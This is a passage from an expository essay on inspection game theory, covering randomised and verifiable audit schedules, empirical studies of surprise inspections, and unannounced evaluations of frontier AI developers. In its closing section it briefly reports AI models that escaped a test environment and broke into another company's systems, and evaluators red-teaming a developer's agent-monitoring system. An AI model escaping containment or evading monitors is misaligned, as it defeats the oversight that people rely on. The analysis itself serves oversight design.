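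A fixed budget is the simplest remedy. If the legislature pays for 210 visits and the agency must return any money it does not spend, the agency saves nothing by skipping a visit. But if the agency makes a separate draw for each of 1,000 factories with probability 0.21, the number of visits varies, and it exceeds 223 in about one year in six. Drawing exactly 210 factories at random gives each the same chance of inspection and never exceeds the budget.

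The calculation is harder when an agency audits only returns that raise a red flag, because it does not know in advance how many there will be. For this case, Yim (2009), in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, looked for the smallest budget that would support a promised audit probability. A rule he calls bounded simple random sampling never needs a larger budget than either of two more obvious rules. When there are enough taxpayers, it does nearly as well as any rule could.

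The agency can also delegate the visits to inspectors who have no reason to skip them. If head office pays a contractor slightly more for each completed visit than the visit costs, the contractor wants to make every visit on the list. But head office could still shorten the list to save money, so delegation only helps if the people who draw up the list do not benefit from the savings.

Reputation can also hold an agency to its announced rate. An agency that skips a visit saves 1, but if factories find out and stop believing its announcements, it loses 1 instead of 0.21 on every later occasion, so the saving is gone after two occasions. However, skipped visits are hard to detect. Even when the agency is honest, a factory with a 21 per cent chance of a visit will go ten occasions without one about 9 per cent of the time. A single factory therefore learns little from its own experience, and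 a court would have the same trouble proving that the agency had not used the probability it promised. Published totals are much more informative, because an honest agency that made 1,000 separate draws would make fewer than 180 visits only about 1 per cent of the time.

### A lottery that outsiders can check

Totals show whether the agency made enough visits, but not whether it chose them at random. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel with a verifiable probability, and suggests that an arms treaty could include a public randomisation device. An agency could hold its draw on television, for example. But a public draw reveals its result, so it is safe only if the violation would already have happened or the inspectors leave for the site at once.

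Cryptography offers a way to hide the result and still let outsiders check it later. The agency could proceed as follows:

1. Before the month begins, the agency picks a long random number, called the seed, and keeps it secret. It publishes the seed's hash, a short string that anyone can compute from the seed but from which nobody can feasibly recover it. It also publishes the rule that turns the seed into a list of visits.
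2. After that, someone outside the agency supplies a public number that the agency could not have predicted, such as the result of the next national lottery.
3. For each factory and day, the agency combines the seed, the public number, the factory's registration number and the date, and computes the hash of the combination. It converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and visits if that number is below 0.21.
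4. When the month is over, the agency publishes the seed. Anyone can check that it matches the original hash, recompute the list and compare it with the visits that took place.

The first hash keeps the agency from changing the seed afterwards, but the public number is also needed to keep it from choosing a convenient seed in advance. Without that number, an agency that wanted to avoid visiting one factory for ten days could try different seeds until it found one that gave no visits, as about one in eleven would.

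The method cannot prevent every kind of cheating. The agency might refuse to publish the seed, so the rules should treat a refusal as a broken promise. An inspector might visit but barely look around. A leaked seed would reveal the list for the whole month, which is a reason to use a new seed each month or even each day.

This lottery is public in one sense, but it is not a correlating device, because the factory's choice is independent of the draw. Before it acts, the factory sees only the hash, the rule and the public number, and none of these helps it predict a visit. The lottery would become a correlating device if the agency published the seed at the start of the month.

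### When the factory cannot see the commitment clearly

The factory may also misread the rate, especially if it has to infer it from past visits. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested his claim with the following game, in which the leader's payoff stands first:

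| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader's choice. If the follower can see that choice, the leader plays S, the follower does the same, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower can't see it, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 3.20.

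Now suppose the follower sees the leader's choice correctly 99 per cent of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader has played S will dismiss any signal of C as an error. The leader then gains by switching to C, because the switch doesn't affect the follower's choice. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both play C, as if the follower could see nothing. Similarly, a factory that was certain of the agency's commitment to an inspection rate of 0.21 would attribute a long gap between visits to chance, so the agency could safely make fewer visits.

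Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. With 1 per cent noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower plays S after a signal of S, and about half the time after a signal of C. The leader's expected payoff is 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Because the leader sometimes plays C, the follower has a reason to respond to the signal.

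The laboratory results support van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller had 20 leaders and 20 followers in each version of the game, and nobody met the same opponent twice. Between the first round and the fifth, the number of leaders who played S rose from 13 to 19 with 1 per cent noise and from 7 to 14 with 10 per cent noise. With no noise, it fell from 15 to 14, perhaps because some participants found the simple version boring and began to vary their choices.

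Besides being noisy, observation may be costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the leader's action were invisible. A follower who thinks they already know the leader's action has no reason to bear the cost of checking it. As in Leipzig, mistakes change the result, and commitment regains its value when players sometimes err, as in quantal response equilibrium. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when followers in a contest can choose how precisely to observe. An agency can avoid much of this problem by publishing its inspection rate and visit records free of charge.

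### Patrols at an airport

Police and security agencies often cannot tell whether an attacker has been watching them. Since 2007, Los Angeles airport has used a program called ARMOR to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. It models the problem as a leadership game in which attackers learn the patrol probabilities through surveillance but do not know where a patrol will be on a given day.

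Suppose one patrol can guard only one of two terminals. An attacker gains 3 from striking Terminal A when it is unguarded, 2 from striking Terminal B when it is unguarded, and nothing from striking a guarded terminal. The airport loses 10 if an attack on A succeeds and 2 if an attack on B succeeds.

If the patrol guards A 60 per cent of the time, the attacker expects 1.2 from either terminal. This is the patrol's equilibrium strategy when the attacker cannot observe it, and the airport then loses 1.67 on average. If the attacker can observe the probabilities, the patrol should guard A very slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, so that the attacker chooses B. The airport then loses only about 1.2. The best schedule is almost the same in both cases, so the airport does not need to know whether the attacker can observe the probabilities.

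Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues proved in 2011 that, in a broad class of security games, every patrol strategy that is optimal under commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. This holds if a team that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, but it can fail when an attacker can strike several targets at once. The result also applies to the running example, where the inspector visits with probability 0.2 with or without a commitment, apart from the tiny margin added to the announced rate. An agency that announces 0.21 has therefore chosen almost the right rate even if nobody reads the announcement.

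### When the inspector also sets the payments

So far the rewards and penalties have been fixed. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the inspecting side chooses them along with the inspection rate. The inspecting side is a user who pays a company to run a language model and worries that the company will secretly substitute a cheaper one.

In a simple case from their paper, the good model costs the company 1 to run and produces work worth 2 to the user. The poor model costs nothing and its work is worthless. The user can tell them apart only through an inspection that costs 1, and cannot fine the company. If the user commits to inspecting at random, the contracts look like this:

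| Chance of an inspection | Payment if the inspection finds good work | Expected payment | Expected cost of inspecting | User's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The user can always do better by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment. But if the inspection rate were zero, the company would never be paid and would use the poor model, so there is no best contract. Becker's advice on fines has the same problem, since in the running example the inspection rate needed for compliance falls towards zero as the penalty grows without limit.

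Saig and colleagues prove that an optimal contract exists again under either of two restrictions. In the first, the user commits to the payments but not to the inspection rate, and so inspects at random only if indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. In the second, the company can never be paid more after an inspection than it would have been without one. The second restriction removes the user's entire gain in the example, because the payment without an inspection must be as large as the promised reward. In other cases, random inspection can still be strictly better than a fixed rule under either restriction. The restrictions are realistic, because few companies would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid.

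The optimum can also be unattainable when the payments are fixed. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider an agency that pays benefits according to what applicants claim and commits to an audit rate for each type of claim. They assume that indifferent applicants will do whatever is worst for the agency, the opposite of Maschler's assumption.

In their example, half of the applicants are entitled to a benefit of 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher benefit is 4. If the agency audits a share *p* of the higher claims, a false claim brings 2 − 4*p* on average and an honest one brings 1, so lying is unprofitable when *p* exceeds 1/4. The agency's payoff approaches 1.875 as the rate falls towards 1/4 from above, but drops to 0.25 at exactly 1/4. No audit rate is therefore optimal, although a rate of 0.26 yields 1.87. In practice,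 the agency only needs to set the rate slightly above 1/4.

A more serious problem is that a fixed budget may not guarantee the audit rate an agency announced, even if it keeps the agency from skipping audits. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the agency can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher benefit, the agency can audit 40 per cent of them, and nobody gains by lying. But if everyone claims the higher benefit, the agency can audit only 20 per cent, and people do gain by lying. Both outcomes are equilibria, and Das and colleagues show that everyone claiming the highest benefit remains one unless the budget covers more than a quarter of all applicants, or 250 audits in this example.

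### Evidence from Indonesia and Brazil

The economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The normal chance of a government audit was about 4 per cent. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction started that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost, and Olken compared these estimates with the official accounts.

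He reported in 2007 that making audits certain reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent of the total. The villages knew about the visit as well as the audit rate, but they could not easily hide what they had left out of a road. They adapted by giving more of the project's jobs to officials' relatives.

Much of the theft continued even though every village in the group expected an audit. In the basic game, guaranteed inspection ends violations because an inspection always finds them and a penalty always follows. If visits to the factory in the running example led to a penalty only one time in six, even daily visits would not deter violations, since 1/6 is below the break-even point of 0.2.

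Brazil has used public lotteries since 2003 to choose which municipalities the federal government will audit. The auditors examine how local governments spent federal money in earlier years, so a mayor who learns the result of the draw can no longer change that spending. Because the draw is public, the government would also find it hard to spare its allies.

Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig studied an experiment in which the government announced in 2009 that it would audit 30 of 120 randomly chosen municipalities a year later. Each of the 120 therefore faced an audit risk of 25 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent elsewhere. The share of local purchasing procedures with irregularities fell by about 17 percentage points. The researchers found no effect on the quality of health services or on compliance with the rules of a cash benefit programme.

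This is the closest of these studies to inspector leadership, because the municipalities knew the rate but not which of them the government would audit. It contrasts with the Uruguayan letters, where firms reacted to the mention of audits but not to the stated probability. This may be because the Brazilian announcement raised the risk fivefold for named municipalities through a lottery they already knew, whereas most of the Uruguayan firms received a modest estimate in an unfamiliar letter.

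Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the same lotteries to study how audits affect later behaviour. In 2018 they reported that auditors found about 8 per cent less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those that had not. The national lottery gave both groups the same formal chance of a new audit, so the announced rate cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute most of it to a greater fear of legal consequences, which suggests that officials had learned more about the penalty than about the chance of another audit.

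## When does it help to hide the date of an inspection?

An agency that has promised a certain number of visits must still decide when to make them. Dresher's early arms control model covers the simplest case, in which an inspector has one visit to use over several days and a factory can violate on at most one of those days. A visit catches only a violation that happens on the same day. The factory sees the visit when it happens, so it always knows whether the visit is still to come. A caught violation is worth 1 to the inspector, a missed one −1, and no violation 0. The factory's payoffs are the opposite. The visit costs nothing in the model because the agency has already paid for it.

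### One visit in three days

Let *v*(*n*) be the inspector's expected payoff when *n* days remain and the visit is unused. With one day left the inspector is certain to come, so the factory complies and *v*(1) = 0. Once the inspector has used the visit, the factory can safely violate on a later day, which gives the inspector −1. On every day but the last, the inspector's payoffs are therefore:

| | Factory complies today | Factory violates today |
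| --- | --- | --- |
| **Visit today** | −1 | 1 |
| **No visit today** | *v*(*n* − 1) | −1 |

If *p* is the probability of a visit today, the factory is indifferent when

−*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*(*n* − 1) = *p* − (1 − *p*).

Both sides of this equation equal *v*(*n*). With two days left, *p* = 1/3 and *v*(2) = −1/3. Putting −1/3 into the equation for three days gives *p* = 1/4 and *v*(3) = −1/2.

The inspector therefore comes on the first day with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 1/4, and on the third with probability 1/2. This means that an inspector who has not come on the first day comes on the second with probability 1/3. The factory violates on the first day with probability 1/4 and, if neither side has acted, on the second with probability 1/3. If the inspector comes and finds nothing, the factory violates the next day. The inspector catches a violation with probability 1/8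 and misses one with probability 5/8.

The inspector keeps half of the probability for a day when the factory is sure to comply because an early visit frees the factory to violate for the rest of the period. The inspector has to hold the visit back often enough to make waiting for it unattractive. If the inspector chose each day with probability 1/3, the factory could wait for the visit and violate the day after. This would work whenever the visit came on the first or second day, so the inspector's payoff would fall to −2/3.

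This problem arises because the factory can count the visits. If the agency instead decided independently each day whether to visit, with a 1/3 chance of doing so, the factory could learn nothing about the second day from a visit on the first. A violation on any day would carry a 1/3 risk of inspection, and the inspector's payoff would rise to −1/3 with no more visits on average. The payoff would also be −1/3 if the inspector had a single visit and the factory could not see whether it had taken place. Avenhaus also stresses that the best way to spread inspections over time depends heavily on what the inspected party learns as they proceed.

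A single visit deters less as the period gets longer. The inspector's payoff over *n* days is *v*(*n*) = −(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is about −0.94 for thirty days. A second visit helps a lot in a short period, raising the payoff over three days from −1/2 to −1/7. Von Stengel shows that the inspection probabilities stay the same if the factory can violate several times, even if the rewards differ. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know whether an earlier violation has gone undetected.

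### The surprise examination

The surprise examination paradox arises from a similar last day. A teacher announces that she will give a surprise exam next week. Her students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would expect it. With Friday ruled out, the same argument rules out Thursday, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that a surprise exam is impossible, and are surprised when she gives one on Tuesday.

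Ferreira and Zamora-Bonilla (2008) report in *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics* that there are over a hundred scholarly articles on the paradox. Many logicians answer that the announcement contradicts itself. Raymond Smullyan divided the announcement into two statements, that there will be an exam and that the students will not know on the morning of the exam that this is the day. If no exam has taken place by Friday morning, the students cannot consistently believe both. But if they therefore doubt that there will be an exam, even a Friday exam can surprise them.

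In *To give a surprise exam, use game theory* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober modelled the teacher and the students as opponents in matching pennies and concluded that the teacher should leave some chance of an exam on the last day. Dresher's inspector keeps the last day available for a similar reason. If the inspector never came on the third day, the factory could violate freely then.

Ferreira and Zamora-Bonilla reduce the week to two days. In one of their versions, the game ends as soon as the students expect an exam, rightly or wrongly. Suppose a surprise is worth 1 to the teacher, an expected exam −1 and a false alarm 0, and the students' payoffs are the opposite. This is Dresher's two-day game, with "expect an exam" in place of "comply". The teacher gives the exam on the first day with probability 1/3, and the students don't expect it that day with probability 1/3, so she surprises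 them with probability 1/9.

A surprise is therefore possible but not certain, which is all an inspector needs. Ferreira and Zamora-Bonilla add that public or private signals would make no difference, just as a correlating device is useless between an inspector and a factory. However, a surprise is possible only if students lose something by revising for an exam that doesn't come. Otherwise they would revise every evening and no exam would surprise them.

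### When secrecy spreads visits too thinly

Hidden dates deter only if the chance of a visit is above the factory's break-even point, which is 0.2 in the running example. Suppose the agency has 1,000 factories to watch but can afford only 150 visits, and each factory has one opportunity to violate:

| How the agency uses its 150 visits | Chance of a visit | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draws secretly from all 1,000 factories | 0.15 for every factory | 1,000 |
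| Announces exactly which 150 it will visit | 1 for those 150, 0 for the rest | 850 |
| Announces a group of 714 and draws secretly within it | 0.21 in the group, 0 outside | 286 |

Complete secrecy is the worst policy here, since it leaves every factory just below the point at which it would comply. Lazear (2006) analysed this choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* by comparing school exams with the policing of speeding drivers. He found that the best rule depends on how hard it is to learn and how much monitoring costs, and that incentives should be concentrated when compliance is difficult. For pupils who find learning hard, this means telling them exactly what the test will cover. The result relies on people responding to the risk on each particular stretch of road or topic, so a threat spread over all of them may be too weak to work anywhere.

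The third policy resembles the crackdowns studied by Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. They imagine 100 citizens, of whom half never commit crimes and half commit one unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. If they announce in advance that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of the population, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes do. Eye colour is unrelated to crime here, but it lets the police concentrate their checks.

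Crackdowns help only if the first checks deter few people and further checks deter more. If each additional check deterred fewer people than the last, the police would do best to treat everyone alike. The advantage also shrinks or disappears if people can easily move between the groups, for example if drivers can take another road or factories can postpone a discharge until the crackdown is over. Under certain conditions, the police never need more than two groups.

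Eeckhout and colleagues applied the theory to highways in the Belgian province of East Flanders. The police announced a stretch of road and a six-hour period, but hid the radar and did not say which direction it would cover. The estimated chance of passing an active radar was about 25 per cent during an announced control on one of the main highways, and roughly 1 to 2 per cent on days without an announcement. Between 2000 and 2002, the police became able to issue more than twice as many tickets. They responded with five times as many announced controls, while the risk during each one hardly changed. This fits the theory, in which more resources should enlarge the crackdown group without changing how closely the police watch it.

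The traffic records from 2000 to mid-2003 imply that about 2.9 per cent of cars passing an announced radar received a ticket, compared with 3.5 per cent at unannounced ones. These are raw figures, and the difference reversed in the first half of 2003, so they are weak evidence that the announcements slowed drivers down. An announcement can also leave plenty of uncertainty. Drivers knew the road and the part of the day, but had only a one-in-four chance of meeting the radar.

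### Incentives or information

A regulator may inspect a firm to deter bad conduct or to learn how good the firm is, and these purposes call for different timing. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied a firm that cares about its reputation and whose quality is persistent but can change. Effort today improves the result of the next inspection, but less if that inspection is far away.

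Suppose that a visit *t* years away motivates the firm with strength e^(−*t*), and that the firm keeps up its effort only while the expected strength is at least 0.5. With fixed dates, motivation is weakest just after a visit, when the next one is furthest away. Visits can then be at most 0.69 years apart, which requires about 1.44 visits a year. For the rest of each cycle, the firm has more motivation than it needs. If visits come at random at a constant average rate of one a year, the expected strength is exactly 0.5 at every moment. Random timing achieves the same effort with about 30 per cent fewer visits.

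Fixed dates are better when the regulator mainly wants information. Just after an inspection it already knows the firm's quality, so another visit a week later would reveal almost nothing. Varas and colleagues found that a regulator who cares about both purposes may do best with a mixture. Each recently inspected firm gets a guaranteed period without inspections. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the others into a pool, from which it picks firms to inspect at random. This assumes that the regulator can commit to its schedule, which raises the same problem as committing to an announced rate.

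The kind of work can also matter. Suppose neglect leaves permanent evidence that any later visit will find, and the agency then closes the project. If effort doesn't affect how long the project lasts, fixed and random dates work equally well. But if effort brings forward a breakthrough that ends the project, fixed dates are best. A researcher who neglects the work will probably still be there when a distant inspection takes place, while a diligent one may have finished by then, which saves the agency a visit.

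A guard at a nuclear plant is in the opposite position. Neglect may cause an accident that ends the job before a distant inspection, so the inspection does little to deter neglect. Random visits work better because one might come tomorrow. They also work better for the researcher if the damage is easy to repair just before an inspection, as when a student crams for an exam.

### What happens when nobody is watching

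Air pollution provides good evidence of how people use a known schedule. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors measure fine particles only once every six days, on dates that the government publishes in advance. The economist Eric Zou used satellite data, which also cover the days in between, and reported in 2021 that particle pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. The 1.6 per cent is an average over all sources of pollution, so if most sources did not respond to the schedule, those that did must have cut their emissions by much more.

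Inspectors can be predictable even if they never announce a visit. Federal rules require each US nursing home to be inspected at least every fifteen months, with an average interval of no more than twelve months across each state. A home that has gone fourteen months without a visit is therefore close to the last day of Dresher's game. Using detailed records of staffing and patients' health, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that effort fell after an inspection and rose as the next one approached, and that patient survival followed the same pattern. They estimated that making the dates unpredictable would raise effort by the same amount as increasing the number of inspections by 12 per cent, or 10 per cent in another version of the paper. In both versions, they estimated that unpredictable inspections would be almost as informative about quality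 as the current ones.

These estimates come from a model fitted to the data, because no regulator had made the change. The visits were already unannounced, so the estimates cover only the gain from removing the remaining predictability. A regulator that now publishes exact dates might gain more.

Inspection results can still be useful when the inspected party prepares for the visit. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, concluded that nursing homes' strategic responses make inspection ratings a poor guide to absolute quality, but that the ratings still predict which homes are better than others. This would be expected if most homes prepare to a similar degree. A family choosing between two homes could then rely on the ratings more safely than a regulator who wants to know whether either home meets the legal standard.

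Restaurants have the same incentive. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), a study of food inspections in Los Angeles County, points out that when compliance is costly, a business that can foresee inspections may comply only when one is likely. However, hiding the dates better costs more if the agency can do so only by inspecting more often. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar risk with AI developers, who could use a predictable schedule to select documents or influence how staff behave.

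### How long does a surprise last?

An unannounced inspection is no longer a surprise once the inspectors arrive. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena studied this using unannounced accreditation surveys, which typically lasted several days, at 1,984 US hospitals. They used Medicare records from 2008 to 2012 to compare patients admitted during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it.

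They reported in 2017 that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted during survey weeks died within thirty days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the other weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points and only just statistically significant. At major teaching hospitals the rates were 5.93 and 6.41 per cent. They found no corresponding improvement in the patient safety measures they examined, so it is unclear what the staff did differently.

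If the effect is real, inspectors who spend a week in a hospital see slightly better care than patients normally receive. Hiding the date keeps people from preparing for the visit, but they can still behave better during it. To observe ordinary conduct, an inspector has to catch it in the first minutes, watch without being recognised, or look at evidence from before the visit.

A Danish trial tested whether surprise helps inspectors find problems. Researchers randomly assigned 23 public hospitals that had agreed to take part, 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. The same group of nine trained surveyors assessed all the hospitals' compliance with 113 indicators covering organisation, patient care and safety. If hospitals used the warning to hide their failings, the unannounced surveys should have found more of them. Lars Ehlers and colleagues reported in 2017 that the unannounced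 surveys found non-compliance slightly less often, by 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2.5 points less to 1.3 points more.

Given the trial's results, surprise is unlikely to have a large benefit for this kind of survey. One plausible reason is that many accreditation standards concern organisation and routine procedures, which a hospital cannot easily change in a few weeks. The trial measured detection and did not test deterrence, that is, whether the prospect of unannounced surveys would improve care over several years.

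### Violations that leave a record

Dresher's inspector needs secrecy because the evidence disappears at the end of each day. If violations left lasting traces, the inspector could announce in advance a visit for the third day and still find any violation from the first two. The factory would comply throughout, and the inspector's payoff would rise from −1/2 to 0.

Even when a violation leaves lasting evidence, late detection is still a problem. Avenhaus considers a nuclear or chemical facility where a thorough inspection at the end of the year will find any violation, so interim inspections can only lead to earlier detection. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the state gains from it.

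Suppose a violation brings the state 10 per year until inspectors discover it, and the penalty is 6. With only the final inspection, at the end of the year, a violation on 1 January brings a net gain of 10 − 6 = 4. Now add an interim inspection on 1 July that also finds any earlier violation and never raises a false alarm. Whether the state violates in January or just after the July inspection, inspectors will discover it within half a year, so the state expects at most 5 − 6 = −1 and complies.

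A secret date could not improve on a published date in the middle of the year. The state can always violate on 1 January, or wait until it has seen the interim inspectors leave. The average time before the visit and the average time after it add up to one year, so at least one of them must be half a year or more. If the secret date tended to fall early, the state would have more reason to wait, and if it tended to fall late, more reason to violate in January.

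Better records can reduce the need to hide inspection dates. Gandhi and colleagues used staffing data to detect the fall in nursing homes' effort afterwards, without visiting any homes. A regulator with reliable daily staffing records that were hard to falsify could penalise the same fall even if every home knew the date of its next inspection. The records would show how many nurses were on duty but not how well they treated patients, so the regulator would still need unannounced visits to check that.

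## What follows for unannounced evaluations of AI developers?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, keep detailed electronic records of what they train and run, but outsiders rarely see them. Most outside evaluators only query a model over the internet shortly before its release. An authority that wants to know what happens inside such a company could announce its visits, keep their dates secret or station people there permanently. Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to surprise visits, so any claim about deterring them is an inference from the inspection game or from other industries.

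### What the law allows in late 2026

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check its developer's compliance or to investigate serious risks. The Office must first consult a board of national representatives, and it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. When the Commission then requests access to the model, it must give its reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusal.

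Under its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission makes this request by a formal decision with a time limit. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

The developer therefore learns that an evaluation is coming, what it is for and when access must begin. If logging is off, it does not learn which questions the evaluators ask, and if access lasts for months, it may not know on which days they ask them. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's article on access requires a minimum notice period, so the Commission could set a very short time limit for providing access.

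Article 92 of the AI Act does not authorize tests or visits without notice, but other EU law does. A 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets national authorities inspect products on site unannounced, and the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems. This power is better suited to products already on sale, such as a hiring program or a medical device, than to a general-purpose model still in training. Any authority can also secretly test a released model through an ordinary customer account, though it will see only the public product.

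Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. But a developer that hires its own auditor will normally also agree on the audit dates with that auditor.

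California relies more on disclosure. Under its 2025 law, SB 53, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. On 9 September 2026, the governor signed two more laws, which regulate auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent verification organisations and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

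Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

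*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes evaluators who have already worked inside the companies by invitation. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI, whose models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and Anthropic promised that this access would be ongoing. The developer would know that these evaluators were present but might not know what they would ask to see next.

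### Two proposals on timing

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a continuous presence, because developers change their models, permissions and monitoring so quickly that findings soon go out of date. Where this is not yet feasible, it recommends regular visits, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

The paper also considers random spot checks, where the developer knows only that a visit may come within an agreed period. These would give evaluators a better view of ordinary conditions and could show whether the findings of an earlier, planned visit still hold. But visitors need vetting, supervision and secure devices, and a developer might have to pause or modify a large training run to accommodate them. The paper does not include spot checks among its main recommendations.

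*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Unannounced inspections appear only at the highest level, which is meant to expose a company actively deceiving its auditors. Brundage and colleagues consider this level infeasible today and suggest it might become possible by late 2027 if investment began soon.

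That judgement applies to a whole package of measures, including hardware checks for tampering and secure logs across all of a company's computers. Surprise visits require none of this technology, and food inspectors have long made them without it. They are also useful against simple violations, not just elaborate deception. The factory in the running example forges no documents, but the inspector still needs to be unpredictable because the factory violates when it expects to get away with it.

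### Evaluations that can miss the violation

In the basic game an inspection always finds a violation, which no evaluator of AI could promise. Let *s* be the probability that an evaluation, if it takes place, finds the violation and leads to the penalty. A developer that violates is then caught with probability *ps*, so it expects (1 − *ps*)*b* − *psf*. This equals the 0 it would get by complying when

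*p* = *b* / (*s*(*b* + *f*)).

With *b* = 2 and *f* = 8, an *s* of 0.5 doubles the break-even rate from 0.2 to 0.4. Below *s* = 0.2, even constant evaluation would not deter the developer.

Weak detection also affects the evaluator. A visit costs *c* and still misses a share 1 − *s* of violations, so the evaluator is indifferent when *c* + *q*(1 − *s*)*d* = *qd*, or *q* = *c*/(*sd*). With *c* = 1 and *d* = 10, this gives:

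| Chance that an evaluation catches a violation | Rate needed for deterrence | Violation rate in equilibrium if the evaluator cannot commit to a rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | None is enough | 1 |

In the last column, the equilibrium violation rate still depends on the auditor's payoffs, which is a concern for the Illinois audits. An auditor that wants to keep a client may not mind much if it misses a violation. If a missed violation lowers the auditor's payoff by 2 instead of 10, the equilibrium violation rate at *s* = 0.5 rises from 0.2 to 1. Illinois requires the auditor to be independent, but the audited company still hires it. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit, with progress by the end of 2026.

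*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and finds a fault in a checked control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching one faulty control is therefore 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one annual audit, and 0.686 over three. The book concludes that better detection or better-targeted checks matter more than additional auditors. Its numbers only partly support this, since perfect detection would raise the annual chance to 0.40, while checking 16 controls instead of 8 would raise it to 0.64. The advice is sound only if automated checks are as cheap as the book assumes.

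The three-year figure may also overstate how well audits deter violations. A developer that skips a safety test to release a model early may have made most of its profit before the second audit. If the penalty does not grow with the time before discovery, the developer may accept a high chance of discovery in the third year.

### A fine of 3 per cent of turnover

The AI Act allows the Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a violation is worth 1 per cent of turnover to the developer and the Commission always imposes the maximum fine. Nobody knows the true gain, which would differ from case to case.

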